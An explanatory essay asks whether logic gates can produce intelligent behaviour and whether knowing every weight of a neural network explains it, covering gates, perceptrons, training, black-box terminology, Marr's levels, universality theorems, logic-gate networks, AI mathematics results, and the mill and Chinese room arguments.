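# Can logic gates produce intelligence, and does knowing every weight of a neural network explain what it does?

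## What are logic gates, weights, black boxes and white boxes?

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, into an output through a very large number of small arithmetic steps. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers that determine how strongly each unit affects the next. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers. The large language models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are neural networks. They run on digital chips, which are made of logic gates, devices simple enough to describe completely in four lines.

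This arrangement raises the questions of whether enough simple gates working together can produce intelligence, and whether complete knowledge of a network explains its behaviour. Anyone with a network's file can read every number in it and repeat every step of its calculation. Many researchers still say that nobody understands how large networks work, while others reply that people already understand a machine they designed and can inspect. Some of the dispute comes from terms with two meanings, especially "black box".

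### Logic gates

A logic gate takes one or two bits, each a 0 or a 1, and produces one bit by a fixed rule. A truth table states the rule by listing the output for every possible input. For four common gates with two inputs, the tables are:

| x | y | AND | OR | NAND | XOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

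NAND is short for "not and", and its column is the AND column with every bit flipped. XOR, "exclusive or", gives 1 when exactly one input is 1. Another gate, NOT, flips its single input.

NAND gates alone are enough to build NOT, AND and OR. A NAND gate that receives the same bit x on both inputs outputs 1 when x is 0 and 0 when x is 1, so it works as NOT. Feeding the output of another NAND gate into this NOT gives AND. Flipping x and y before they enter a NAND gate gives OR, because the output is 0 only when both flipped bits are 1, which means x and y are both 0. NOT therefore takes one NAND gate, AND takes two and OR takes three.

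AND, OR and NOT gates can be combined to produce any truth table. The textbook chapter *Boolean Logic* (Nisan and Schocken, 2005) describes a method that joins the inputs of each row whose output is 1 with AND, putting NOT before every input that is 0 in that row, and then joins the resulting terms with OR. Its example has three inputs, x, y and z, and outputs 1 on the rows 010, 100 and 110, so the method produces three terms of three inputs each. A person may notice that the table is equivalent to (x OR y) AND NOT z, which needs far fewer gates. The method always produces a logic circuit, meaning gates wired so that the outputs of some are the inputs of others, but the circuit may be larger than necessary. A truth table for 100 inputs would have 2^100 rows, more than a million trillion trillion.

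Gates also do arithmetic. To add two bits, an XOR gate produces the sum digit and an AND gate produces the carry. Chains of such adders handle long numbers, and multiplication reduces to shifting and adding. Every sum and product in a neural network on a digital chip is computed with operations like these. A few gates connected in a loop can also store a bit, which gives the machine memory. The logic is the same whatever the gates are made of. Most gates today are made of transistors etched in silicon, but Nisan and Schocken mention magnetic, optical, hydraulic and pneumatic gates, and even some built from Tinkertoys.

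### Artificial neurons

An artificial neuron, or unit, multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the products. It outputs 1 if the sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, reaches a threshold and 0 if it does not. Frank Rosenblatt developed units of this type, called perceptrons, in the 1950s and 1960s, inspired by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts, who had described nerve cells as logical devices.

The online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, in its chapter *Using neural nets to recognize handwritten digits*, illustrates the idea with someone deciding whether to go to a cheese festival. Good weather has a weight of 6, while willing company and a nearby bus or train each have a weight of 2. With a threshold of 5, only the weather affects the decision, because the other two weights add up to 4. If the threshold drops to 3 and the weights stay the same, the person will also go in bad weather,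 provided there is both company and transport.

A single unit can also act as a logic gate. For example, a unit could multiply each of its two inputs by −2, add 3 to the sum, and output 1 if the total is positive and 0 otherwise. The totals for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are 3, 1, 1 and −1, so the unit outputs 0 only when both inputs are 1, which makes it a NAND gate. Since networks of NAND gates can produce any truth table, networks of these units can too.

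A single unit cannot compute XOR, however. The input 00 must give 0, so the threshold t must be greater than 0. The inputs 01 and 10 must give 1, so each weight must be at least t, and their sum must be at least 2t, which is more than t. The input 11 therefore also reaches the threshold and gives 1, but XOR requires 0. The lecture notes *Limitations & Breakthroughs* derive the contradiction in much the same way. According to a companion chapter, *The XOR Problem*, this result helped cause a slump in neural-network research that lasted from about 1969 to 1986.

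Three units are enough. Two of them look at the inputs: an OR unit with weights 1 and 1 and threshold 1, and a NAND unit with weights −1 and −1 and threshold −1. An AND unit with weights 1 and 1 and threshold 2 takes their two outputs. Each unit gives 1 when its sum is at or above its threshold. (The festival textbook asks for a sum strictly above it, and under that rule the thresholds would have to be slightly lower.)

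| Input | OR unit: sum, output | NAND unit: sum, output | AND unit: sum, output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 0, gives 0 | 0, gives 1 | 1, gives 0 |
| 01 | 1, gives 1 | −1, gives 1 | 2, gives 1 |
| 10 | 1, gives 1 | −1, gives 1 | 2, gives 1 |
| 11 | 2, gives 1 | −2, gives 0 | 1, gives 0 |

The last column is XOR, which the intermediate step makes possible. The inputs 01 and 10, which must give the same answer, both reach the AND unit as 11, while the other two inputs reach it as 01 and 10. A single unit cannot compute XOR from the original inputs, but it can from these intermediate values. *Breaking Through*, from the same lecture notes, describes this as a change of coordinates, and adds that the data determine the change in a trained network, whereas a practitioner chose it in older methods.

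The whole network consists of nine numbers (six weights and three thresholds). With the labels, it is easy to see that the network checks whether at least one input is on, but not both. Without the labels, the nine numbers would describe the network just as completely, but a reader would have to work out the method, which in this case takes a minute.

### How a language model gets its weights

Nobody sets the weights of a large network by hand, and units with a hard threshold make it difficult to find them automatically. A slight change to a weight usually leaves such a unit's output unchanged, but occasionally flips it from 0 to 1, with unpredictable effects later in the network. The usual remedy is to replace the sudden jump with a smooth curve. A classic choice is the sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), where z is the weighted sum minus the threshold. Far from the threshold, the unit behaves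 almost as before, with an output of about 0.993 when z is 5 and about 0.007 when z is −5. Near the threshold, small changes have small effects. For example, moving z from 0 to 0.1 moves the output from 0.5 to about 0.525. Calculus then makes it possible to work out, for every weight in the network, whether a slight increase would make the final error larger or smaller.

People choose a language model's architecture (the layout of units, layers and operations), its data and its training rule. Most leading models use an architecture called the transformer, whose "attention" mechanism gives more influence to the parts of the text that matter most at each point. During pre-training, the model receives a passage and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). The training software compares this prediction with the actual next token, calculates which way to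 move each weight to reduce the error, and moves them all slightly. This procedure is called gradient descent. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 experts, pre-training uses billions or trillions of examples and takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Post-training then adjusts the weights further, using selected examples and rewards for answers that people prefer or that a computer can verify as correct.

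Running the finished model is simpler because the weights stay fixed. The model computes probabilities for the next token, and the software around it picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. Developers therefore have the weights and know both the rule that produced them and the arithmetic that uses them. But the same report describes the inner workings of these models as poorly understood.

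### Two kinds of black box

In ordinary usage, a black box is a system whose inputs and outputs people can observe but whose workings are hidden or obscure. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin calls a model a black box if it is either too complicated for any human to comprehend or proprietary. Her main example of the proprietary kind is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether a person will be arrested again after release. According to *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (2026), COMPAS's documentation indicates that complexity is not what makes it a black box. Rudin reports that three simple rules, mainly about age and past offences, predict rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS does.

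When a language model's weights are free to download, anyone can inspect them, but doing so does not reveal why the model gave a particular answer. Outsiders who study the leading commercial models face this problem and secrecy as well. *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (Ku, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) points out that computer scientists have built systems they do not understand, and that companies keep many of the weights to themselves.

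Even so, people often make the two complaints together. *Political sense-making in "individual" human-technology-world relations* (2026) observes that the black-box metaphor is used both to say that people do not know how an algorithm works and to protest that the public cannot scrutinise it. Opacity also depends on the person, since a program may baffle a judge but be plain to an engineer. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* cites Jenna Burrell's 2016 list of the sources of opacity, which includes technical illiteracy alongside secrecy and complexity. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) is about a separate kind of opacity, the lack of understanding of how the weights change during training.

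"White box" has the same ambiguity. Das and Rad (2020), in *Opportunities and Challenges in Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, use it for any network whose architecture and weights are known, but note that knowing them does not make the network explainable. *Trusted Artificial Intelligence* (2021) similarly argues that neural networks are white boxes to their developers, who can analyse every internal state, and that users see a black box only because their access is restricted. Investigators of AI accidents need finer distinctions, so *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) reserves "white-box access" for those who have the weights, the training data and the training pipeline, and uses "grey-box access" for those who have only material such as logs and prompts.

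All of these definitions concern access. *Human Factors in Model Interpretability* (2020) instead defines a white-box model as one whose structure lets people follow the logic of its decisions, though it acknowledges that even such a model can grow too large to follow. A downloadable language model is therefore a white box under Das and Rad's definition and a black box under this one, even if everyone agrees on the facts about the model.

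### Levels of description

In work published in 1982, the neuroscientist David Marr proposed three levels for describing any system that processes information. The top level describes the problem the system solves. Marr called this the computational level, a name that misleads many newcomers. The algorithmic level describes the steps and internal representations the system uses to solve the problem. The implementation level describes the physical parts that carry out those steps.

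The task of a traditional chess program, which programmers wrote line by line, is to choose a good move in any position. Its algorithm might be to list every legal move, every reply and so on for six turns, and score each resulting position by counting material (3 points for a knight, 5 for a rook). It would then pick the move that leads to the best score, assuming both sides play for the best score they can get. Its implementation is the code, the machine instructions that a compiler makes from the code, and the logic gates that carry out those instructions.

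Knowing which task a system performs is not enough to identify its algorithm. The three-unit network computes XOR by checking whether at least one input is on and whether both are, while Nisan and Schocken's gate circuit checks for "x without y" and for "y without x". Knowing the algorithm is also not enough to identify the implementation, since one algorithm can have many. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (2026) mentions Python on a MacBook, C++ on a PC and a person sorting index cards by hand.

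For an opponent of the chess program, the most useful level to know is the middle one, the algorithm. Somebody who knows that the program looks six turns ahead can set a trap that closes on the eighth. Knowing that it tries to win doesn't help, and a diagram of its gates contains everything about its play but in a form no player could use. In a hand-written program, the algorithm is in the source code because a programmer put it there. When a network learns chess from examples, people choose the task and can inspect the implementation, but nobody chooses the algorithm. Ku and colleagues make the same point about language models, whose algorithms and representations emerge in training and have no obvious location in the network.

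The top level, the task, can still be informative. Ku and colleagues describe work by McCoy and colleagues, who reasoned from the training task alone. They argued that a model that has learned to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on problems where that shouldn't matter. They asked GPT-4, a model from 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was right 97% of the time when the answer was 30 and 17% when the answer was 29, presumably because people write "30" more often. When it decoded a simple cipher, it scored 51% if the message was a likely sentence and 13% if it was an unlikely string of words. Analyzing the task showed the researchers where to look for errors, but not what procedure GPT-4 follows when it counts.

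There is an explanatory gap between knowing all of a network's parts and knowing why it behaves as it does, and most of that gap lies at this algorithmic level. Philosophers of mind use the same phrase for a different problem. Joseph Levine introduced it in 1983 for the difficulty of explaining why a physical process in the brain comes with conscious experience, such as why the activity of certain nerve cells feels painful. A full account of how a model counts letters would close the first gap for that behaviour, but could leave open whether the model experiences anything.

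## Can logic gates produce intelligent behaviour?

Intelligence here means how well a system solves problems, including new ones, across many subjects. By this definition, a machine that proves a theorem nobody has proved before shows some intelligence, whatever happens inside it. Whether the machine is also conscious is a separate question. Not everyone accepts the definition or its consequences. The philosopher John Searle argued that a program could give all the right answers without understanding anything, and the physicist Roger Penrose argued that human mathematical insight exceeds what any program can do.

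If capability is the test of intelligence, the case that logic gates can produce it rests on two facts. In theory, gates and memory can carry out any program that fits in the memory, and in practice, programs already solve hard problems.

### From threshold units to universal machines

In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published a mathematical model of nerve cells in which each cell either fires or stays silent at each tick of a clock. A cell fires if enough of its ordinary inputs fired at the previous tick and none of its inhibitory inputs did. Like the threshold units in the XOR network, these cells can act as AND and OR gates, and a cell with one input that always fires and one inhibitory input acts as a NOT gate. McCulloch and Pitts showed that nets of these cells can compute any logical function. A net with loops also has memory, because a signal can keep circulating after its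 cause has gone. A researcher who was a student in the 1950s recalls, in an interview with Web of Stories, that AND, OR and NOT cells were enough for "any kind of more complicated machine you can think of".

Alan Turing had already worked out in 1936 what such a machine could do. His imaginary machine has an unlimited tape, a head that reads and writes one symbol at a time, and a finite table of rules. At each step, the machine looks up its current state and the symbol under the head in the table, which gives the symbol to write, the direction to move and the next state. Turing then constructed a table for a universal machine, which reads a description of any other machine from its tape and imitates it step by step. This is why a laptop can run both a chess program and a language model on the same circuit, with each program stored in memory as data.

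Logic gates can implement a Turing machine's rule table. A machine with eight states and two symbols needs three bits for the state and one for the symbol, so its table has 16 rows. Each row gives five bits: three for the next state, one for the new symbol and one for the direction. This is a truth table with five output columns, and AND, OR and NOT gates can produce any truth table. Memory replaces the tape. The only limit this adds is that real memory is finite, so a real computer can run only programs that fit in it.

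*From MNIST to ImageNet* (Brändle, Aczel and colleagues, 2025) points out that all computation on digital hardware consists of operations such as AND, OR and NOT. A neural network on a digital chip is therefore a logic circuit with memory. Most main memory stores bits as electric charge, but loops of gates could store them too. Training runs on the same kind of chip, so gates also carry out the search for the weights, although people wrote most of the text that guides that search.

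### How many gate operations does one token take?

If a language model has 7 billion weights, each stored as an 8-bit whole number, and uses each weight once per token, in one multiplication and one addition, then each token takes about 14 billion arithmetic operations.

A circuit can multiply two 8-bit numbers the way a person does long multiplication on paper. It first multiplies every bit of one number by every bit of the other, which takes 64 AND gates, because AND is multiplication for single bits. It then adds the eight shifted rows. A standard layout does this with 48 full adders, which add three bits and take 5 gates each, and 8 half adders, which add two bits and take 2 gates each. The total is 64 + 240 + 16 = 320 gates. The running sum of products needs more bits than a single product. If it has 32, adding a product to it takes 32 full adders, or 160 gates.

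Each weight therefore requires 480 gate operations, and 7 billion weights require about 3.4 trillion for one token. A person who worked out one gate operation per second would need more than 100,000 years.

The figure depends on several choices. It counts XOR as a single gate, and a circuit made only of NAND gates would need nearly twice as many. It leaves out the comparisons between tokens in the attention mechanism, the smooth functions between layers, and the movement of data to and from memory. Some models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which lowers the count. Higher precision raises it. *Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks* (Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues, 2022) puts a 32-bit floating-point adder or multiplier at 1,000 gates or more, which would bring the total to at least 14 trillion. Both totals count gate operations, not separate gates, since a chip reuses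 its gates.

### What the universality theorems leave out

A chip can run any network, but that doesn't settle what networks can compute. The best-known result on this is the universal approximation theorem. For any continuous function f on a closed and bounded region of inputs, and any tolerance ε greater than 0, there is a network with a single layer of units between input and output whose output is within ε of f(x) for every x in the region. The theorem holds for almost any curve that each unit applies to its weighted sum, as long as the curve is not a polynomial.

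*An all-transistor physical-learning transformer can be trained to perform in-context learning* (Abbott and Machta, 2026) describes the version with one input, for units that output their weighted sum when it is positive and 0 otherwise. The graph of such a network consists of straight pieces. Each unit adds a kink, and the weights set its position and angle. With enough kinks, the graph can follow any smooth curve. For example, ten equal pieces can follow x² between 0 and 1 with an error of at most 0.0025, and a hundred pieces reduce the error to 0.000025.

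The theorem sets no limit on how many units this takes. If ten pieces are enough for one input, a similar grid for two inputs has 100 cells, and a grid for the 784 pixels of a small image has 10⁷⁸⁴. A well-chosen network may need far fewer units, but the theorem doesn't guarantee this, or anything about inputs outside the region.

A network that runs once from input to output takes a fixed number of steps, but some programs need more steps for harder inputs, so a network has to run in a loop to imitate every program. In the 1990s Hava Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag proved that a looping network of fixed size can imitate any Turing machine, provided its units can hold numbers of unlimited precision. The network stores the machine's tape in the digits of two such numbers, one for the part to the left of the head and one for the part to the right. To add a bit to a stored number q, the network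 replaces q with q/4 + 1/4 if the bit is 0, and with q/4 + 3/4 if the bit is 1. The latest bit is then 1 exactly when q is at least 3/4. To remove that bit, the network multiplies q by 4 and subtracts 1 if the bit is 0, or 3 if it is 1.

Each stored bit takes two binary digits, so a 32-bit number can hold at most 16 bits of tape. A network of fixed size and precision has only finitely many states, so, like a laptop, it can't imitate every Turing machine. Jorge Pérez and colleagues later proved a similar theorem for transformers that produce their output one token at a time, also assuming unlimited precision. In practice, a language model can use its own text as the tape, writing down intermediate steps and reading them back, until it reaches the maximum length of text it can handle.

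None of these theorems shows that training will find the right weights. Abbott and Machta train a small circuit of resistors and diodes, with one input, to fit a set of points. The circuit can represent the target, but training leaves a flat stretch where all the diodes are off and the output stays at zero. They also discuss a simple lookup task, in which the network must find an earlier occurrence of the last character in a string and return a character near it. This is very hard for ordinary layered networks to learn, even though the approximation theorem covers them. In simulation, a transistor circuit with a transformer-like attention mechanism did learn it. Architecture therefore affects what training finds, even when two architectures can represent the same functions.

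Training can sometimes find an exact procedure. *Universal Transformers for Circuit Computations* (2026) describes tiny transformers that start from random weights and learn to evaluate nested expressions such as (1 AND (0 OR 1)). On each pass through its loop, the network counts brackets to find the most deeply nested parts, then replaces them with their values. The paper reports perfect results on expressions longer than those in training. However, the networks were given considerable help. Their design included a component suited to counting brackets, and the number of passes was set to match the depth of the problem.

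### Networks trained directly as logic gates

Language models use gates to do arithmetic, and that arithmetic produces their output. Petersen and colleagues showed in 2022 that training can also choose the gates, with no weights in the finished network. Each node has two inputs, chosen at random at the start and then fixed. A truth table for two inputs has four rows, so there are 2⁴ = 16 possible gates, and training chooses one for each node.

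Gradient descent needs quantities that change smoothly, so during training the bits become numbers between 0 and 1 and each gate becomes a formula. AND becomes ab, OR becomes a + b − ab, and XOR becomes a + b − 2ab. For inputs of 0.9 and 0.2, these give 0.18, 0.92 and 0.74. Each node also has 16 adjustable numbers that determine the weight given to each possible gate, and its output is the weighted average of the gates' outputs. A node with 70% of its weight on AND and 30% on OR would output about 0.40. If a higher output would reduce the final error, the next adjustment moves weight towards OR. After training, every node keeps only the gate with the largest weight. The network has a group of output gates for each image class and picks the class whose group outputs the most 1s.

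The test images came from MNIST, a set of small pictures of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, a network of 384,000 gates got 98.47% right, about the same as an ordinary network with 22.6 million weights. Replacing the mixtures with single gates changed the accuracy by less than 0.1 percentage points. CIFAR-10 was much harder, partly because random wiring ignores which pixels are next to each other. In *Convolutional Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, Petersen, Kuehne and colleagues (2024) therefore applied the same small trees of gates across the whole image, so that a pattern learned in one part could be recognised in another. They also started every node as a gate that mostly passes on one input unchanged, which made deeper networks trainable.

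Bührer, Plesner and colleagues (2025) moved from images to translation in *Recurrent Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks*, using gates that carry information from one word to the next. They tested their network on English-to-German translation using BLEU, which measures overlap with human translations on a scale from 0 to 100. The network scored 5.00 during training and 4.39 after the switch to single gates, while a GRU, an older type of network, scored 5.41 under the same conditions. All of these are very poor translations, so the experiment shows only that gates can learn something about language.

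More recent work has tried to explain why larger gate networks improve so little. *On the Depth Scalability of Logic Gate Networks* (An, Kim and colleagues, 2026) traces part of the problem to random wiring, which connects almost every early gate to almost every output, so the training signals from different outputs cancel or fade. Its solution gives each gate one input from the gate directly before it and one from the original image. Accuracy then rose with depth, up to 150 layers, although 88.4% of the gates in one trained 100-layer network simply passed their value along. In *Fully Trainable Deep Differentiable Logic Gate Networks and Lookup Table Networks* (Mommen, Keuninckx and colleagues, 2026), training chooses the wiring as well as the gates.

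| Network | Task | Gates | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Petersen and colleagues (2022) | MNIST | 384,000 | 98.47% |
| Petersen and colleagues (2022) | MNIST | 48,000 | 97.69% |
| An and colleagues | MNIST | 800,000 | 98.33% |
| Petersen and colleagues (2022) | CIFAR-10 | 5.12 million | 62.14% |
| Petersen and colleagues (2024) | CIFAR-10 | 61 million | 86.29% |
| An and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 10.24 million | 59.61% |
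| Bührer and colleagues | English to German | 1.526 million, plus 16.4 million ordinary parameters that encode words | 4.39 BLEU |

The image encodings and training set-ups differ, so the rows are only roughly comparable. With random wiring and the same 10.24 million gates, An and colleagues got 55.66% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Gate networks have trouble with harder image-recognition tasks. Brändle and colleagues tested them on shrunken photographs from ImageNet, a much larger collection, and found that they came close to an ordinary network for up to 100 classes but fell behind with more. In a six-layer network, each output depends on at most 2⁶ = 64 of the 9,216 input bits, or 0.7% of the image. Park, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Overcoming Kernel Redundancy for Scaling Logic Gate Networks*, found that widening a network mostly added near-copies of existing gates. They reduced this duplication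 by choosing a group of gates to suit each image, but still reached only 13.35% on a task with 200 classes. They acknowledge that gate networks remain less accurate than mature architectures and that building one on the scale of a large language model is still difficult.

The difficulty comes from this way of training, not from a limit on what gates can compute. An engineer could write out the arithmetic of any ordinary network with better accuracy as gates and get exactly the same answers.

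### Results in mathematics and physics

Language models run on logic gates and memory, so gates and memory can achieve whatever these models achieve. The clearest achievements are in mathematics, where a new proof can't be a copy of an old one and a computer can check every step.

In one early case, a general-purpose OpenAI model with no special training for mathematics disproved Paul Erdős's conjecture about the unit-distance problem, which he posed in 1946. The problem is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat surface can be exactly one unit apart, and Erdős conjectured that this number grows only slightly faster than n. Outside mathematicians checked the model's proof. Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* described it as the first AI proof that would probably have appeared in the field's top journal if people had produced it without AI.

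In October 2026 OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991. It implies that waves can't stay extremely focused in a small area for long. According to РБК-Україна's *Зламав гіпотезу 1991 року*, mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019, and the AI proof covers every dimension. The models produced the final version on 18 October, and a version in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, followed the next day.

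UA.News' *OpenAI presents three claimed scientific results* reports that the proof also settles two other famous problems in every dimension, Stein's restriction conjecture and the Kakeya conjecture. The Kakeya conjecture is about how much space thin tubes pointing in every direction can save by overlapping. Hong Wang and Joshua Zahl proved the three-dimensional case only in 2025. In Quanta Magazine's *‘Once in a Century’ Proof Settles Math’s Kakeya Conjecture* (2025), the mathematician Nets Katz called their proof "a once-in-a-century kind of result". OpenAI's announcement also included a refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which is about the time needed to solve certain logic problems.

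The amount of computation behind such results varies widely. OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presents new results on ten problems, which an internal model obtained with about $2,000 worth of tokens in total. The Next Web reports that OpenAI used about 10,000 agents over 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid flow. The agents proved that a three-dimensional flow can develop in finite time a singularity, a point where the solution breaks down.

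Companies choose which results to announce, so a list of solved problems doesn't show how often the models fail. A single success is enough for an existence proof, but estimating reliability requires a fixed set of problems and a count of every failure. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) provides this for theoretical physics, using 50 problems collected from specialists, with unpublished answers that were hard to guess. A typical problem would take a world expert in that exact area about a day or less, and experts in neighbouring areas considerably longer.

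One problem is to calculate the Page time, a time scale in the theory of black holes, in a four-dimensional model. A published paper solves a similar model with five dimensions. An agent has to find that paper, adapt its equations and write a program that solves them without breaking down at the endpoints. One of the paper's authors needed about a day for this. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could search the web and run programs, got 49 of the 50 answers right at an average cost of less than $3. Without web search it still got 92%, which Chandra and colleagues take as a sign that the model has memorised much of the literature. Memorised formulas alone wouldn't give the answers, because each problem changes the original calculation. But some contributors used AI tools while preparing their solutions, so a few answers may have leaked.

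Chandra and colleagues call these "turn-the-crank" problems, in which a known method extends a known result. Physicists also have to construct theories, decide which questions to ask and turn them into calculations, but TheoPhysEval does not test these skills. As of October 2026, Chandra and colleagues knew of no notable breakthrough in theoretical physics by an AI agent working alone.

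## Do the classic arguments against thinking machines rule gates out?

A system's capability is what it can do, which other people can test, for example by checking a proof it wrote. Understanding is harder to define, but it includes knowing what words refer to, such as that a "hamburger" is something people eat. Consciousness means having experiences, such as tasting the hamburger. A system can have one of these without the others. A newborn baby is probably conscious but can do very little. A pocket calculator adds faster than its owner, but hardly anyone thinks it understands numbers or feels anything.

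Of four well-known arguments against thinking machines, only the one from Gödel's theorem, which J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose defended, sets a limit on what machines can do. The other three, Leibniz's mill, Searle's Chinese room and integrated information theory, concern understanding or consciousness, so a machine that matched people at every task would not refute them.

### Leibniz's mill

In *Monadology*, which he began in 1714, the German philosopher Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz asks the reader to imagine a machine that thinks and feels, enlarged in proportion until a visitor can walk into it as into a mill. The visitor would find only parts acting on other parts, and nothing that would explain a perception. Leibniz concludes that perception belongs to simple substances, which have no parts, and not to machines.

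The argument has two premises: any property a machine has by nature must follow from the size, shape and motion of its parts, and no combination of sizes, shapes and motions explains a perception. In *Leibniz’s Mill Argument Against Mechanical Materialism Revisited*, Paul Lodge points out that the mill adds no further premise. It only illustrates how few properties a mechanical explanation can use. Replacing the mill's cogs with transistors makes no difference to the argument.

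One reason to accept the second premise is that nobody can conceive of such an explanation. Duncan, in *Leibniz's Mill Arguments Against Materialism*, finds this reasoning in Leibniz's *New Essays*, and the best objection to it on the same page. Leibniz argues there that matter can't naturally have the power of attraction Newton described, because nobody can conceive of a mechanical explanation for it. Physicists went on to accept gravity without one. Duncan adds that Leibniz could be wrong about gravity and still right about minds, but the case shows how unreliable people are at judging what is inexplicable. Patricia Churchland, in *The Hornswoggle Problem*, objects to modern arguments about consciousness on similar grounds, because they draw conclusions about what people can never discover from what people don't know now.

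As Lodge notes, Leibniz wrote in 1702 that failing to conceive of something doesn't prove it impossible, unless it also conflicts with reason. He had a stronger argument available in his definition of perception as the representation of many things in a unity. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gottfried Leibniz* explains this with a mirror. The top of the mirror shows the top of a person's body, the bottom shows the feet, and the whole image is just a collection of these smaller images. Somebody looking at the same person has a single, unified view. If machines can represent things only piece by piece, and perception requires a unified whole, then no machine perceives.

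Networks aren't quite like mirrors, though. In the XOR network, neither input alone determines the output. Leibniz could answer that the output unit still has parts, but that answer relies on his view that only a thing without parts can perceive, which his materialist opponents had no reason to share. That view also implies that brains can't perceive. A visitor to an enlarged brain would find cells releasing chemicals onto other cells, and nothing that looked like a thought. Leibniz accepted this consequence because he believed in immaterial souls. Anyone who thinks brains produce minds needs to identify some further difference between neurons and gates before using the mill argument against computers.

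If sound, the argument would show that machines have no perceptions, and therefore no experiences, but it would not limit what they could do. Duncan quotes a 1702 letter in which Leibniz granted that "a machine could produce the most wonderful things in the world" and denied only that it could perceive them.

Leibniz's mill also bears on explanation, whatever it shows about consciousness. A visitor could see every part without knowing what the whole is doing, just as someone could read the nine unlabelled numbers of the XOR network without learning its method. But a visitor to a real mill can work out what it does by following the grain until it comes out as flour. No comparable method is known for finding an experience among the parts, which is why the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens Leibniz's problem to what philosophers now call the hard problem of consciousness.

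### Searle's Chinese room

In the late 1970s, Roger Schank's group at Yale had a program that answered questions about simple stories. In one example, a man orders a hamburger, gets it burned to a crisp and storms out without paying. Such a program can answer that he didn't eat it, although the story never says so. Some researchers held that the program literally understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) argued that it understood nothing.

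Searle, who knows no Chinese, imagines himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing and a set of rules in English. The rules tell him which symbols to hand back in response to which others, and he identifies the symbols only by their shapes. He doesn't know that the people outside call the batches a script, a story and questions, and call the symbols he hands back answers. The rules are so good that nobody can tell his answers from a native speaker's, but he still doesn't understand any Chinese.

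The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces Searle's argument to two premises and a conclusion. If "strong AI" is true, there is a program for Chinese that makes any system that runs it understand Chinese. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese. Therefore, strong AI is false. Searle explains this by saying that a program has syntax (rules about the shapes of symbols), but syntax alone doesn't give the symbols meaning.

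The most common objection, the systems reply, is that Searle is only one part of the room, and that the whole system, including the rules, his notes and the stock of symbols, understands Chinese even if he doesn't. Searle answers that he could memorise the rules and symbols, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The whole system would then be inside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

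This answer assumes that Searle would understand whatever any part of him understood. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Cole and Ned Block both argue that memorising the program would create something closer to two persons in one head. In Cole's example, people outside ask "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?" The Chinese replies won't give Searle's height or his breakfast, because his memories and beliefs play no part in producing them. If running the program creates any understanding, it belongs to someone else, whose beliefs come from the program, so Searle's ignorance of Chinese isn't evidence against this other mind.

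Cole's reply blocks Searle's proof, but it doesn't prove that a second mind exists. Searle objects that the only reason to posit one is that the answers are good, when the dispute is about whether good answers are enough. He adds that his stomach can also be described as processing information, yet nobody thinks it understands anything.

The thought experiment is also persuasive partly because it has us picture one man with one rule book. If the program were a language model with 7 billion weights, the weights alone would fill 3.5 million pages at 2,000 to a page, and he would need many lifetimes to compute a single token. Searle's argument requires only that this be possible in principle, but a person's intuition about what a system that large would understand is weak evidence.

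Paul and Patricia Churchland (1990), in *Could a machine think?*, illustrate the danger with a man who waves a magnet in a dark room. James Clerk Maxwell had proposed in 1864 that light consists of electromagnetic waves, and a moving magnet produces such waves. The room stays dark because the man waves the magnet too slowly to make visible light, by a factor of about 10¹⁵, but an observer might conclude that Maxwell was wrong. In Searle's second scenario, a gymnasium full of people imitates a network, and none of them understands Chinese. The Churchlands reply that no neuron understands English either, although a whole brain does. They also calculate that the simulation would need at least 10¹⁴ people, more than the populations of 10,000 Earths.

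The Churchlands expected programs like Schank's to fail because of their architecture, and put their hopes in brain-like networks whose units all work at once. They thought Searle's argument didn't apply to such networks because they don't manipulate symbols by rules. But a neural network on a digital chip runs as a program, and a person with enough time could do its arithmetic on paper. So if the Chinese room argument works against Schank's program, it also works against a language model.

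Searle argued that running the right program isn't enough to make a machine think, but not that machines can't think. He considered brains to be machines that think, and he considered it an empirical question whether another material could have the same causal powers. To apply his argument to a simulated brain, he imagined a man opening and closing valves in a system of water pipes, with one connection for every synapse in a Chinese speaker's brain. The pipes reproduce the pattern of neuron firings, but Searle held that understanding depends on what neurons physically cause, and that the pattern leaves this out. He didn't identify the causal powers that neurons have and pipes or transistors lack, so nobody can test whether a chip has them.

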